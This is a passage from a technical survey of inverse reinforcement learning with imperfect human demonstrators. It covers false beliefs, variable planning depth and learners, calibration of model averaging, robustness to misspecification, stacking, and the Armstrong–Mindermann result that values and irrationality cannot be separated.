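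In a grid world, the usual method failed to learn the rewards of simulated demonstrators with false beliefs about the dynamics, because it assumed that their beliefs were true. The same method learned the rewards accurately when it used beliefs estimated beforehand. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues note that learning a demonstrator's beliefs correctly is usually too difficult when the rewards are unknown.

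Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game with nine possible landing sites. The beliefs fitted to their play corresponded to a slower game than the real one, as if the players underestimated the forces on the craft. Software then replaced each command with the one whose real effect best matched what the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less, and their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

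This is encouraging but indirect evidence about what the players believed. The assistance also reduced average speed by 30%, which might help any beginner. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because they lack the capacity to use the full one. More time to think might help such a player but not one with false beliefs.

Inverse rational control, a method from neuroscience, estimates a demonstrator's reward and beliefs together. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) developed a version for continuous movement in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, and Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues (2020) extended it in a paper with the same title. In the task, an animal sees a "firefly" flash in virtual reality and has to stop close to where it appeared. The unknowns include how far the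 animal thinks its controls move and turn it, how noisy its senses are, and its reward function.

Kwon and colleagues search for the values that make the recorded movements most probable, averaging over the sensory signals an experimenter cannot see. With 500 trajectories of about 5 to 15 time points each, the estimates came close to the true values.

This success is consistent with Reddy and colleagues' result. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that inferring both reward and beliefs is ill-posed in general but can work when the model is sufficiently constrained. The firefly model has only a few parameters, and the tests used simulated agents built to belong to the model family. Daptardar and colleagues also acknowledge that a good fit to a real animal would not show that the animal belongs to that family.

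Kwon and colleagues' method returns a single best estimate. The earlier paper also reports 95% intervals, calculated from the curvature of the likelihood around the best fit. These intervals describe alternatives close to the best fit, but would miss a very different combination of rewards and beliefs that fits equally well.

### Planning depth that changes from moment to moment

People may look many steps ahead in one situation and only a few in another. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, model this with several policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, h. Each policy uses a learned estimate for anything beyond its horizon. The predicted behaviour is a mixture:

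P(a|s) = Σ over h of p(h|s) · π_h(a|s)

The weights p(h|s) depend on the state, so the model can represent a demonstrator who plans further ahead on an open road than in heavy traffic, or the reverse.

To learn the reward, they train a network called a discriminator to distinguish people's actions from those of the simulated policies, while the policies learn to earn the reward that the discriminator implies. They then fit the depth weights to the human data by maximum likelihood. The data come from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's in episodes held back from training.

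| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth for everyone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting depth vary with the state improves prediction by three to four points over keeping it fixed within each episode. Direct imitation predicts even better without inferring any reward, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

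The richer planner seems to have changed the reward very little. Its rewards had correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86 with those from the unlimited-planning model, only slightly lower than the correlations between repeated runs of the new method (0.80 and 0.87). The training procedure may be partly responsible, because it gives all depths equal weight while the reward is being learned. Later evidence that someone was looking only two steps ahead therefore cannot change the estimate of what they want. Kim and colleagues report that learning the reward and the planning depth together gave worse predictions.

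The inferred depths are also uncertain. On the highway, the change in depth near another car was weakly reproducible across training runs, at 0.17 to 0.28. It correlated with questionnaire scores for impulsivity, which suggests that it contains some information about the drivers, but one run's depth estimate is too unreliable to treat as a fact about a person.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

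Someone new to a task changes their behaviour as they find out what works, or what they like. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) infer the reward from such a demonstrator by simulating the learning. For each candidate reward function, the observer works out what the demonstrator would have experienced so far, updates the demonstrator's estimated Q-values, and calculates the probability of the next actions. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to compare the candidates. The observer knows the learning rule and β, so only the reward is uncertain.

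A beginner's choices can reveal more about their preferences than an expert's. If two buttons each give an apple or a banana at random, an expert who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets an apple and likes it will tend to press the same button again. If the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, and the beginner expects the button to give the same fruit again, then with β = 1 they repeat the choice 73% of the time after a fruit they like and 27% after one they don't. A repeat after an apple therefore multiplies the odds that they prefer apples by 2.7.

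Giles and Chan found a similar advantage in a 5-by-5 grid world when β was 2, but the expert was more informative when β was 10. They also tested observers who mistook a learner for an expert, or an expert for a learner. After 181 demonstrations, these observers gave the true reward a probability barely above the 4% it started with as one of 25 possible rewards.

Getting the details of the learning rule wrong was less serious. One parameter, λ, sets how much the simulated learner relies on actual outcomes rather than its own estimates of what will follow. When the true value was 0.5, an observer who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. But these were all simulated learners with closely related rules. Giles and Chan leave open whether people learn this way, and they leave inferring the learning rule itself to future work.

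*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from May 2026, proves what an observer can learn without knowing the rule. It first considers a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with always acting optimally shrinks to zero. When the learner faces the same choice repeatedly, an observer who copies the learner's previous action does almost as well as the learner. However, no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards. Someone who always picks option A may value only A or may value all the options equally, and always picking A is no-regret in either case.

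The result is better for a learner who follows the Boltzmann model with a known β and whose reward estimates approach the truth. The observer can then use the log-odds of how often the learner has chosen each option so far to estimate reward differences, as with any Boltzmann demonstrator.

Early exploration distorts the frequencies, but its influence fades. If the learner's total error over T steps grows no faster than √T, the observer's total error grows roughly as √(T·log T), so the average error per step tends to zero. The bound is weak when some options are very rare. The method also requires the true β to set the scale, and it doesn't use changes in behaviour, which made Giles and Chan's beginner so informative.

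### Several biases at once

Real demonstrators may have many of these limitations at once. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fits such a combination to language models playing three games about sharing resources. The reward has weights for the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The planner has a discount factor, a probability of looking only one step ahead, a precision parameter like β, a tendency to repeat the last action, and a lapse rate.

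Some of these parameters can have the same effect on behavior. A player with a discount factor of 0 makes the same choices as one who always looks a single step ahead, so an observer cannot tell from short-sighted play alone which limitation is responsible. This doesn't matter if the observer only wants to infer the reward and would infer the same reward in both cases.

Abels and colleagues found that fitting rewards and limitations together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning, and that a model fitted in one game had some predictive value in the others. This transfer is better evidence than a good fit within one game, because a bias that only fit the quirks of that game should not transfer. They also instructed the language models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities. The inferred weights broadly matched the instructions but sometimes diverged, which could mean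 that the inference was wrong or that the language model did not follow the instructions.

### The cost of computation

Each added bias multiplies the number of planning problems. Suppose an observer of Alice and Beth considers ten values each for the café's reward, the donuts' reward, β, k and one belief. That makes 100,000 planning problems for naive walkers, 100,000 for sophisticated ones and 10,000 for those who do not discount, who have no k. Adding one more bias with ten settings raises the total from 210,000 to 2.1 million.

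Evans and colleagues' walkers account for their own future noise when they plan, so the observer cannot reuse one set of Q-values for every β, as it could with the plain Boltzmann model. It has to solve the planning problem separately for each combination of parameters.

The individual problems also get larger. With hyperbolic discounting, the value of a later state depends on how long after planning it is reached, so the observer may need a separate value for every state at every delay. If the walker is unsure which restaurants are open, the plan also has to cover what they might see on the way and how they would respond.

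According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in one sweep of a standard solution method is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A problem with four continuous variables, ten grid points for each and five actions has 10,000 states and takes about 500 million operations per sweep. Adding two more variables multiplies the operations per sweep by 10,000, unless the problem has special structure. The number of sweeps also rises steeply when the discount factor is close to 1.

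Reddy and colleagues save computation by estimating beliefs first and then holding them fixed, which discards any remaining uncertainty about them. Kim and colleagues save computation by using only four depths, but each round of training still takes 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time as the standard method.

Kwon and colleagues do most of the planning in advance. They train one neural network to act well across the whole range of rewards and beliefs, with the reward and belief parameters as extra inputs. Evaluating a new combination then doesn't require solving a new planning problem. The network could in principle also make it practical to sample from a full joint posterior, though its errors would affect every likelihood. It still covers only the biases that the researchers thought to include. Learning the planner itself from data would avoid that limit, but the family of possible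 planners would be much wider.

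## When averaging over demonstrator models gives calibrated uncertainty

Averaging over a family of demonstrator models gives calibrated probabilities when the family contains the process that produced the behaviour and the prior matches how common each combination of reward and demonstrator parameters is among the people observed.

To see why, suppose each demonstrator's reward and parameters come from the prior, and their behaviour D follows the model with those values. Let X be a claim about the reward, such as "R1 is true", and let q(D) = P(X|D) be the probability the observer gives it after marginalizing over the demonstrator parameters. Among all the cases in which the observer arrives at 80%, the share in which X is true is

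P( X | q(D) = 0.8 ) = E[ P(X|D) | q(D) = 0.8 ] = E[ q(D) | q(D) = 0.8 ] = 0.8

The first step averages over all the data sets that lead to 80%, and the second uses the definition of q. The argument works for any other probability, and a similar one works for intervals. The argument doesn't depend on the Boltzmann formula, so it also applies to families of demonstrator models that include discounting or false beliefs.

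In the earlier example with two rewards, the observer assigned R1 a probability of 0.74 after seeing three As in four choices. Suppose 3,000 people make four choices each. Each value of β applies to 1,000 of them, and R1 is the true reward for half of each group.

| β | People who pick A exactly three times | Of these, R1 is true for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| 1 | 239 | 210 | 88% |
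| 5 | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| All | 502 | 373 | 74% |

The 0.74 is therefore right 74% of the time, but only on average over the three groups. It is too high for careless people and too low for careful ones. If everyone had β = 0.2, it would be right only 60% of the time. Among such people, the gap is larger after four As in a row, when the observer would give R1 a probability of 0.97 but be right only 69% of the time.

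An error of this kind fades as choices accumulate, because the family still includes β = 0.2. If someone with β = 0.2 picks A in 22 of 40 choices, averaging over β gives 0.70, compared with 0.69 if β is known. The error does not fade for quantities the data cannot determine, such as the separate values of β and reward size when only their product can be inferred.

Biologists have tested the condition on the prior in simulations of evolutionary trees. *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* recounts that when the priors precisely matched the conditions used to simulate the data, the average posterior probability accurately predicted the share of correct inferences. With vague priors, the average could be too high or too low, depending on the shape of the true tree.

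Such simulations cannot show whether the family contains the true model, because their data come from the family itself. In the horsefly example in *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*, every parameter passed the calibration test, but in a separate check, trees simulated from the fitted model differed slightly from the trees inferred from the real data.

### When the true demonstrator is outside the family

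Suppose a person's real choice probabilities are p₀, and no member of the family reproduces them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much worse a member p predicts the person's choices than p₀ itself would, in log-probability per choice:

KL(p₀‖p) = Σ over a of p₀(a) · log [ p₀(a) / p(a) ]

It is zero only when p matches p₀. After n independent choices, the evidence for p over another member p′, measured in log-odds, averages

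n · [ KL(p₀‖p′) − KL(p₀‖p) ]

The odds in favour of the closer member therefore grow exponentially, even if it is a poor description. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that the posterior concentrates near the members with the smallest divergence, and describe how fast. However, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which prior weight near the closest member is not enough for this concentration.

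In an ordinary family with a few continuous parameters, the posterior's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n whether or not the family contains the truth. A narrow posterior therefore means that we have precisely located the member closest to the person, but that member may still be far from the person.

Averaging thus turns into selection as data accumulate, even when no candidate is better than the others. Suppose someone is indifferent between A and B and picks each half the time, but the observer considers only R1 and R2, both with β = 1, which are equally wrong. The log-odds for R1 equal the number of As minus the number of Bs. The size of this difference typically grows like √n, where n is the number of choices, so the observer tends to become confident in one of the two rewards by chance. The probability of being more than 99.7% sure of either reward is 62% after 100 choices and 96%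 after 10,000.

Allowing β to be close to 0 would solve this problem, because the family would then include a demonstrator who chooses almost at random. A free β can represent random errors of any size, but not systematic ones.

### A bias that a free β cannot absorb

Suppose R1 is true, so A is better for the person by their own values, but they feel drawn to B and pick it in 30 of 40 choices. The table shows how each combination of reward and β fares when the person's real probability of picking B is 75%.

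| Reward | β | Predicted share of B | Divergence per choice | Posterior after 40 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (true) | 0.2 | 45% | 0.186 | 0.0006 |
| R1 (true) | 1 | 27% | 0.501 | below 0.0001 |
| R1 (true) | 5 | 1% | 3.19 | below 0.0001 |
| R2 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.086 | 0.03 |
| R2 | 1 | 73% | 0.001 | 0.97 |
| R2 | 5 | 99% | 0.694 | below 0.0001 |

After averaging over β, the observer assigns probability 0.9994 to the wrong reward. The inferred rationality level does not indicate a problem either, since almost all the probability is on β = 1.

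Allowing more values of β would not help much. With the Gamma(1,1) prior from the earlier example, which allows any positive value, the wrong reward still gets a probability of 0.9986. Under the true reward, no β predicts the person's choices better than random choice, which loses 0.13 in log-probability per choice compared with the person's real behaviour. R2 with a suitable β loses nothing. The short-sighted demonstrators that Ghosal and colleagues simulated also erred systematically, which is one reason a fitted β often did worse than the oracle.

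The observer can avoid the false certainty only if the family of demonstrator models includes the bias. Suppose β is 1, and the observer thinks it equally likely that the person has no bias or that a pull toward B adds 2 units to its appeal, whatever the person values. R1 with the pull then predicts the same 73% as R2 without it, so each reward ends up with a probability of about 50%. The observer no longer believes in the wrong reward, but has learned almost nothing about what the person wants.

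### Tempering and stacking

Statisticians have other ways to limit the damage from a family that does not contain the truth. One is to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power t between 0 and 1:

P(R,β|D) ∝ P(D|R,β)^t · P(R) · P(β)

With t = 0.1, ten choices count as one. The 40 choices of the person drawn to B then carry as much weight as three Bs and one A, so the wrong reward gets posterior probability 0.74 instead of 0.9994. This is better, but the posterior still favors the wrong reward, and 4,000 similar choices would make that reward nearly certain again.

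Tempering also discards good evidence. If a person does follow the Boltzmann model and picks A 30 times in 40, the observer's confidence again reaches only 0.74, when more than 0.999 was justified. The observer can't choose a suitable t by checking predictions either, because the untempered posterior predicts that the person drawn to B will pick it about 73% of the time, which is very close to the true rate.

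Stacking combines the candidate models' predictions and does not try to decide which model is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call ordinary Bayesian model averaging flawed when the true process is not among the candidates, and recommend stacking on the basis of simulations and real data. It chooses weights w, which are non-negative and add up to 1, to maximize

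Σ over i of log [ Σ over k of w_k · p_k( aᵢ | all the other choices ) ]

Here p_k is the prediction of model k. Each model predicts each choice from the other choices, so it can't gain weight by fitting the choice it predicts.

Suppose one demonstrator model predicts that a person will pick A 95% of the time, another predicts 50%, and the person picks A in 75 of 100 choices. With equal priors, ordinary averaging puts 99.99% of the weight on the second model, so it predicts A about half the time. Stacking puts 56% of the weight on the first model and 44% on the second, so it predicts A 75% of the time.

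The theoretical justification for stacking is only partial. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that stacking becomes the best Bayesian choice in large samples for one class of problems in which the candidates do not include the true model. The proof does not cover problems in which a true model exists but nobody can specify it, which seems to describe human behaviour better. Clyde and Iversen still got good results using stacking on such problems.

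The main drawback of stacking for reward inference is that its weights are not probabilities that a reward is true. In the table above, any mixture of the six combinations that predicts B 75% of the time fits equally well, so the total weight on the wrong reward could be anything from 55% to 100%. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that when the purpose is to imitate someone, the inferred preferences need not be their real ones. Stacking is better suited to imitation than to finding out what the person wants.

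### Reading a low β as a warning

The person drawn to B looked rational because one of the candidate rewards, R2, explained their choices. Without R2, more than 99.9% of the weight would have moved to β = 0.2, the lowest value available. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues use this shift to detect when none of a robot's candidate rewards explains a person's behavior.

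Their robot arm carried a cup from a shelf to a table. Each candidate reward weighted the path's efficiency, its distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. The researchers used 19 weight vectors, all of length 1 so that values of β were comparable, and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The prior was uniform over the 171 combinations. The researchers calculated the probability of a demonstrated path by comparing it with 1,500 sampled alternatives.

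If the most probable β for every candidate reward is below a chosen threshold, the robot can either stop and ask for clarification or continue and average over β. Near β = 0, all rewards predict the same behaviour, so the reward posterior stays close to the prior and the robot largely ignores the input. In such cases, averaging over β gives honest uncertainty even though the candidate rewards don't include the true one.

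Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the correct reward with a high β. Using all 12 together also identified this reward, but the best-fitting β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration, because two people had passed too close to the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had no feature for that distance, and the posterior spread over all the rewards at the lowest values of β.

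The warning failed when the person was in a different starting position. Some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from these, with a high β, that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took paths that ignored the laptop, and β fell again when the researchers combined all the demonstrations. More varied data can therefore expose a wrong explanation that fits one demonstration well.

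The opposite mistake also occurred. Under the robot's formula, the best way to keep the cup close to the table was to push it down immediately and then slide it along, but most people lowered it gradually. Even though the robot had the right feature, a single demonstration of this kind looked noisy and did not clearly identify the reward. All 12 demonstrations together did identify it clearly.

#### Corrections in real time

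The full joint posterior takes too long to compute while someone is pushing a moving arm, so Bobu and colleagues use an approximation for corrections. The robot estimates β from wasted effort:

β = k / [ 2λ · ( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) ]

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. If someone pushes the arm straight down, the two pushes are almost the same and β is high. If they twist the cup upright and happen to lower it slightly, most of the effort changed no feature the robot knows about, and β is low. The robot uses recorded pushes to convert β into a probability that a known feature explains the correction, and changes its estimate of the reward less when that probability is low.

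In data from another 12 people, β was significantly higher for corrections to features the robot could represent (p = 0.0017). A user study with 12 participants compared this method with using a fixed β. Estimating β significantly reduced regret when people corrected something the robot could not represent (p = 0.001), but did not significantly change it for other corrections (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

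These last ratings make sense, because a robot that ignores a correction still cannot do what the person wanted. The study was also small. The researchers could measure regret because they told participants which feature to correct and showed them the desired path, but people at home may want several things at once.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot distinguish a missing reward from a wrong model of human behaviour. A low β is a useful warning, but carelessness, a missing feature and an unmodelled bias can all produce one, and each calls for a different response, such as collecting more data, adding a feature or adding a bias. They also warn that the problem gets harder with richer sets of rewards, because some wrong reward can explain almost any single input. A high β is therefore only weak evidence that the model is correct.

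### How far a small error can spread

No family of demonstrator models will describe a person exactly, so it matters how much error a slightly wrong model can cause. Hong and colleagues' worst-case theorem applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

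The proof constructs this demonstrator by making them overvalue tiny regions around the actions in the data. In a simple example, actions lie between 0 and 1, and the reward parameter determines whether high or low actions are better. The observer sees the single action 1 and infers that high actions are better. In fact low actions are better, but the demonstrator hugely overvalues a tiny region next to 1, which contains the observed action. This region can be so narrow that the observer's model of the demonstrator hardly differs overall from the true one. Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, since the bias has to be tailored to the data.

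Their linear bound, described earlier, excludes such cases by requiring the log-probability of each action to curve downwards at least at a rate c as the reward parameters change. With unlimited data and a single best-fitting reward, the bound has a short proof. The inferred reward is the one that fits best, and it cannot predict the person better than their real choice probabilities do. Moving from the inferred reward to the true one therefore lowers the average log-probability by at most the divergence between the person's real behaviour and what the model predicts under the true reward. Because of the curvature, moving a distance x from the best fit lowers it by at least c·x²/2. So

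x² ≤ (2/c) · KL

The curvature condition can fail even in a simple maze. Hong and colleagues give a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is optimal when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing someone go up is therefore evidence for two separate ranges of reward, and a small change in the model can shift the best fit from one to the other.

The bound can also be very loose. For an error in the discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

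2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ̃ − γ*| / [ (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*) ]

where γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ* the person's own. Their grid worlds had five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person's own factor were 0.97, the formula would allow a divergence of about 670. The squared error in the reward could never exceed 9 in that experiment, so the combined bound would say nothing unless c were above about 150.

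The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In simulations of short-sightedness and false beliefs about the dynamics, the reward error rose less than proportionally with the divergence. In the moon-landing game, however, the researchers improved the assumed model by gradually mixing in a policy trained to imitate the players, so each step moved it directly towards the right answer. Correcting one bias at a time, as a psychologist might, may not improve the model as steadily.

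These theorems concern a single best-fitting reward. For full posteriors, Hong and colleagues cite two earlier results. Owhadi and colleagues (2015) found two similar models that led to opposite conclusions, and Sprungk (2020) found that inference is stable under a different measure of the distance between models.

### A small error that reverses a preference

Whether an error counts as small depends on how you compare rewards. Suppose a person with β = 1 values A at 0.1 more than B, but a slight bias adds 0.2 to B's appeal. They pick A 47.5% of the time, instead of the 52.5% that the Boltzmann model predicts. With unlimited data, the observer concludes that B is better by 0.1. This reverses the person's preference, even though the squared error is 0.04, almost exactly Hong and colleagues' bound.

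Skalse and Abate object to this measure in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They use a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated. Under this distance, no demonstrator model whose behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee an inferred reward close to the true one if the observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the model predicts. Fixing the overall size of the reward does not help, because most of that size can come from parts that cancel out and never affect behaviour.

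Both measures are useful. Acting on the reversed preference would lose this person only 0.1 per choice. But if the observer applied the conclusion to a decision with larger amounts of A and B at stake, the wrong sign would matter much more than the small squared error suggests.

### Which errors are harmless

A wrong β preserves the ranking of all policies, as reported earlier. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model tolerates a much wider range of errors if the observer only needs to know which policies are best. The demonstrator must take every action with nonzero probability and must take the best action in each state most often, but their mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. Given unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of rewards, the observer can therefore still identify the best policies when the demonstrator slips equally often whatever the stakes. The person drawn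 to B does not meet these conditions, and neither does a daily smoker who would be better off abstaining.

A model of perfect choice is not robust to any misspecification. The maximum-entropy model, which assumes people get extra reward for behaving randomly, preserves the ranking of policies only if its only error is in the weight on randomness.

Errors in the discount factor have no such guarantee. For example, suppose a person with a factor of 0.9 thinks A is worth 1 now and B is worth nothing. An observer who assumes 0.91 could explain the same choices by supposing that A carries a penalty of 909 now and B carries a penalty of 1,000 one step later. At 0.91, the later penalty counts as 910, so A is better by 1, which matches the person's choices. At the correct factor, the later penalty counts as 900, so the inferred penalties make B better by 9.

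Skalse and Abate show that examples like this exist for any two different discount factors, however close, in every environment where actions affect what happens next. The inferred reward can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward. A wrong model of where actions lead has the same effect. An observer who averages over β but fixes the discount factor at a conventional value therefore protects only against a wrong β, which is the less harmful of the two errors.

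The discounting result is a worst case over all possible rewards, whereas calibration is an average over a prior. In the example, the misleading explanation needed two costs of around a thousand that nearly cancelled out. A prior that makes such costs very improbable gives that explanation little weight, and the remaining ones may all be close to the truth. Skalse and Abate describe how to turn this into a guarantee. If the true reward has a 95% chance of being in some restricted set, the observer searches within that set, and the model is robust there, then the inferred reward is close to the true one with a probability of at least 95%. It is difficult to find a set that excludes the misleading rewards without excluding what the person wants.

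## When the family is so wide that values and irrationality cannot be separated

One way to avoid the danger of leaving a bias out of the family is to include every possible planner. Such a family always contains the demonstrator's true planner, so it cannot be misspecified. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine the drawback of this approach in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume the observer knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly and only has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

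### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that returns the policy for every reward function meets this condition.

The example of a daily smoker illustrates the effect on the posterior. Suppose someone is either content to smoke or wants to quit, and either smokes every day or never does. Only four planners are then possible, because a planner assigns one of the two behaviors to each of the two preferences.

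| Planner | If content to smoke | If wanting to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Does what is better | Smokes | Abstains |
| Does what is worse | Abstains | Smokes |
| Smokes regardless | Smokes | Smokes |
| Abstains regardless | Abstains | Abstains |

To average over planners, the observer needs a prior on them:

P(π|R) = Σ over p of P(π|R,p) · P(p)

If all four planners are equally probable, daily smoking has a probability of one half under either reward. So an observer who started with a two-thirds probability that the person wants to quit still has two thirds after seeing them smoke daily. The same happens in larger problems. With n possible policies and equal weight on every planner, each reward function leads to the observed policy under 1/n of the planners, so marginalizing over the planners leaves the prior on rewards unchanged.

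Unequal weights let the observer learn something. Suppose the weights are 60%, 5%, 30% and 5%, in the order of the table. Daily smoking then has a probability of 90% if the person is content and 35% if they want to quit, so the probability that they want to quit falls from 67% to 44%. But this change comes entirely from the weights. Another ten years of daily smoking would leave the probability at 44%, because the explanations consistent with the first observation all predict those years equally well.

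Watching the person in new environments does not solve the problem either. If we know the person plans perfectly, it can narrow the reward down to an unknown scale and constant. But a planner that ignores the reward can produce whatever the person does in each new environment, so it fits the behavior with any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

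### Three explanations that always fit

Some of the planner-reward pairs that fit a policy are degenerate, meaning that they reproduce the behaviour without telling us anything useful about what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three, which fit any policy at all:

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** The person smokes whatever their reward function is, and values nothing.
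- **A greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person does.** Each action the person takes is worth 1 and every alternative 0, so each cigarette was exactly what they wanted.
- **An anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward.** Each action the person takes is worth −1 and every alternative 0, and the person always picks the worst option available.

An assistant that believed the first explanation would have no reason to act. If it believed the second, it would help the smoker carry on as before, and if it believed the third, it would try to prevent everything they do.

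The regret from acting on a wrong reward can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, who showed that however the observer acts, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose. This is because every reward R has a negative, −R, and the best policy for one is the worst for the other. The observer's regrets under R and −R therefore add up to the whole gap between the best and worst policies.

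Suppose the best policy is worth 10 under R and the worst is worth −10. A policy worth 4 under R has a regret of 6 if R is true, but 14 if −R is true. A policy worth 0 has a regret of 10 either way, which is half the maximum and the lowest regret the observer can guarantee.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for two worlds that produce the same records but call for different actions. The probabilities of choosing correctly in the two worlds add up to at most one, so in at least one of them the observer is wrong half the time or more. For example, if someone's messages describe dinners but never reveal whether they want a commitment, more messages of the same kind will not help the observer find out.

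### Why simplicity does not settle it

When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the thing in question. A prior based on this measure roughly halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program. The degenerate pairs look contrived, so we might expect such a prior to penalize them, but they turn out to be simple:

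1. Applying a planner to its reward produces the policy, and this takes only a short instruction. The policy therefore cannot be much more complex than the simplest pair that explains it.
2. Another short instruction, such as "reward whatever this policy does", turns the policy into a degenerate pair.
3. All three degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest explanation.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes a short instruction. For every pair that captures what a person wants, a pair with exactly the opposite values is about equally simple.

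The theorem that any reward can explain any policy holds without conditions, but the results about complexity hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, which here means those in which these instructions are short. Measures of complexity in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translation program, but that constant can be as large as we like. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for a person's true planner and reward, making that pair the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and note that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

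The size of the constants matters, because two pairs that are about equally simple can still differ greatly in prior probability. If reversing a pair adds one bit, the original is twice as probable under the prior. If it adds ten bits, the original is about 1,000 times as probable, which would be enough for many purposes. But the true pair may not be the shorter one, and observing more behaviour cannot change the odds between them.

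The remaining step in the argument is the conjecture that any pair a sensible person would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it informally. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A good account of these people would have to explain why this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

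However, people's behaviour contains the same details, so the policy is complex too. The shortest program for someone's behaviour might even work by applying their real planner to their real reward, in which case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the right one. A better argument is that the right pair must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which the behaviour alone does not determine. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. This makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it. The result about opposite values does not depend on the conjecture.

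Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalizing slow programs seems to disfavor the greedy planner, which must run the whole policy once for every action it compares. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a version that avoids these repeated runs by finding the policy in the reward's source code and running it once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would probably allow mixtures, such as an indifferent planner in half the states and a greedy one in the rest.

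### Demonstrators who prefer the worse option

Adding a reversed planner to the two-reward example shows how it affects the posterior. As before, A is better under R1 and B is better under R2. Suppose the observer gives prior weight ε to demonstrators who tend to choose the worse option, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β·Q) instead of exp(β·Q).

Under R1, such a person behaves exactly like an ordinary demonstrator under R2. Let p be the probability of R1 that the observer would have reached without these people in the family. If the two rewards start out equally probable and β has the same prior for both kinds of person, the posterior becomes

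P(R1) = (1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p)

The table uses the earlier prior on β, with equal weight on 0.2, 1 and 5.

| ε | P(R1) after 3 As in 4 choices | After 30 As in 40 | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | above 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the person keeps favouring A, p approaches 1, so P(R1) stops at 1 − ε. At ε = 0.5 it never leaves 0.5.

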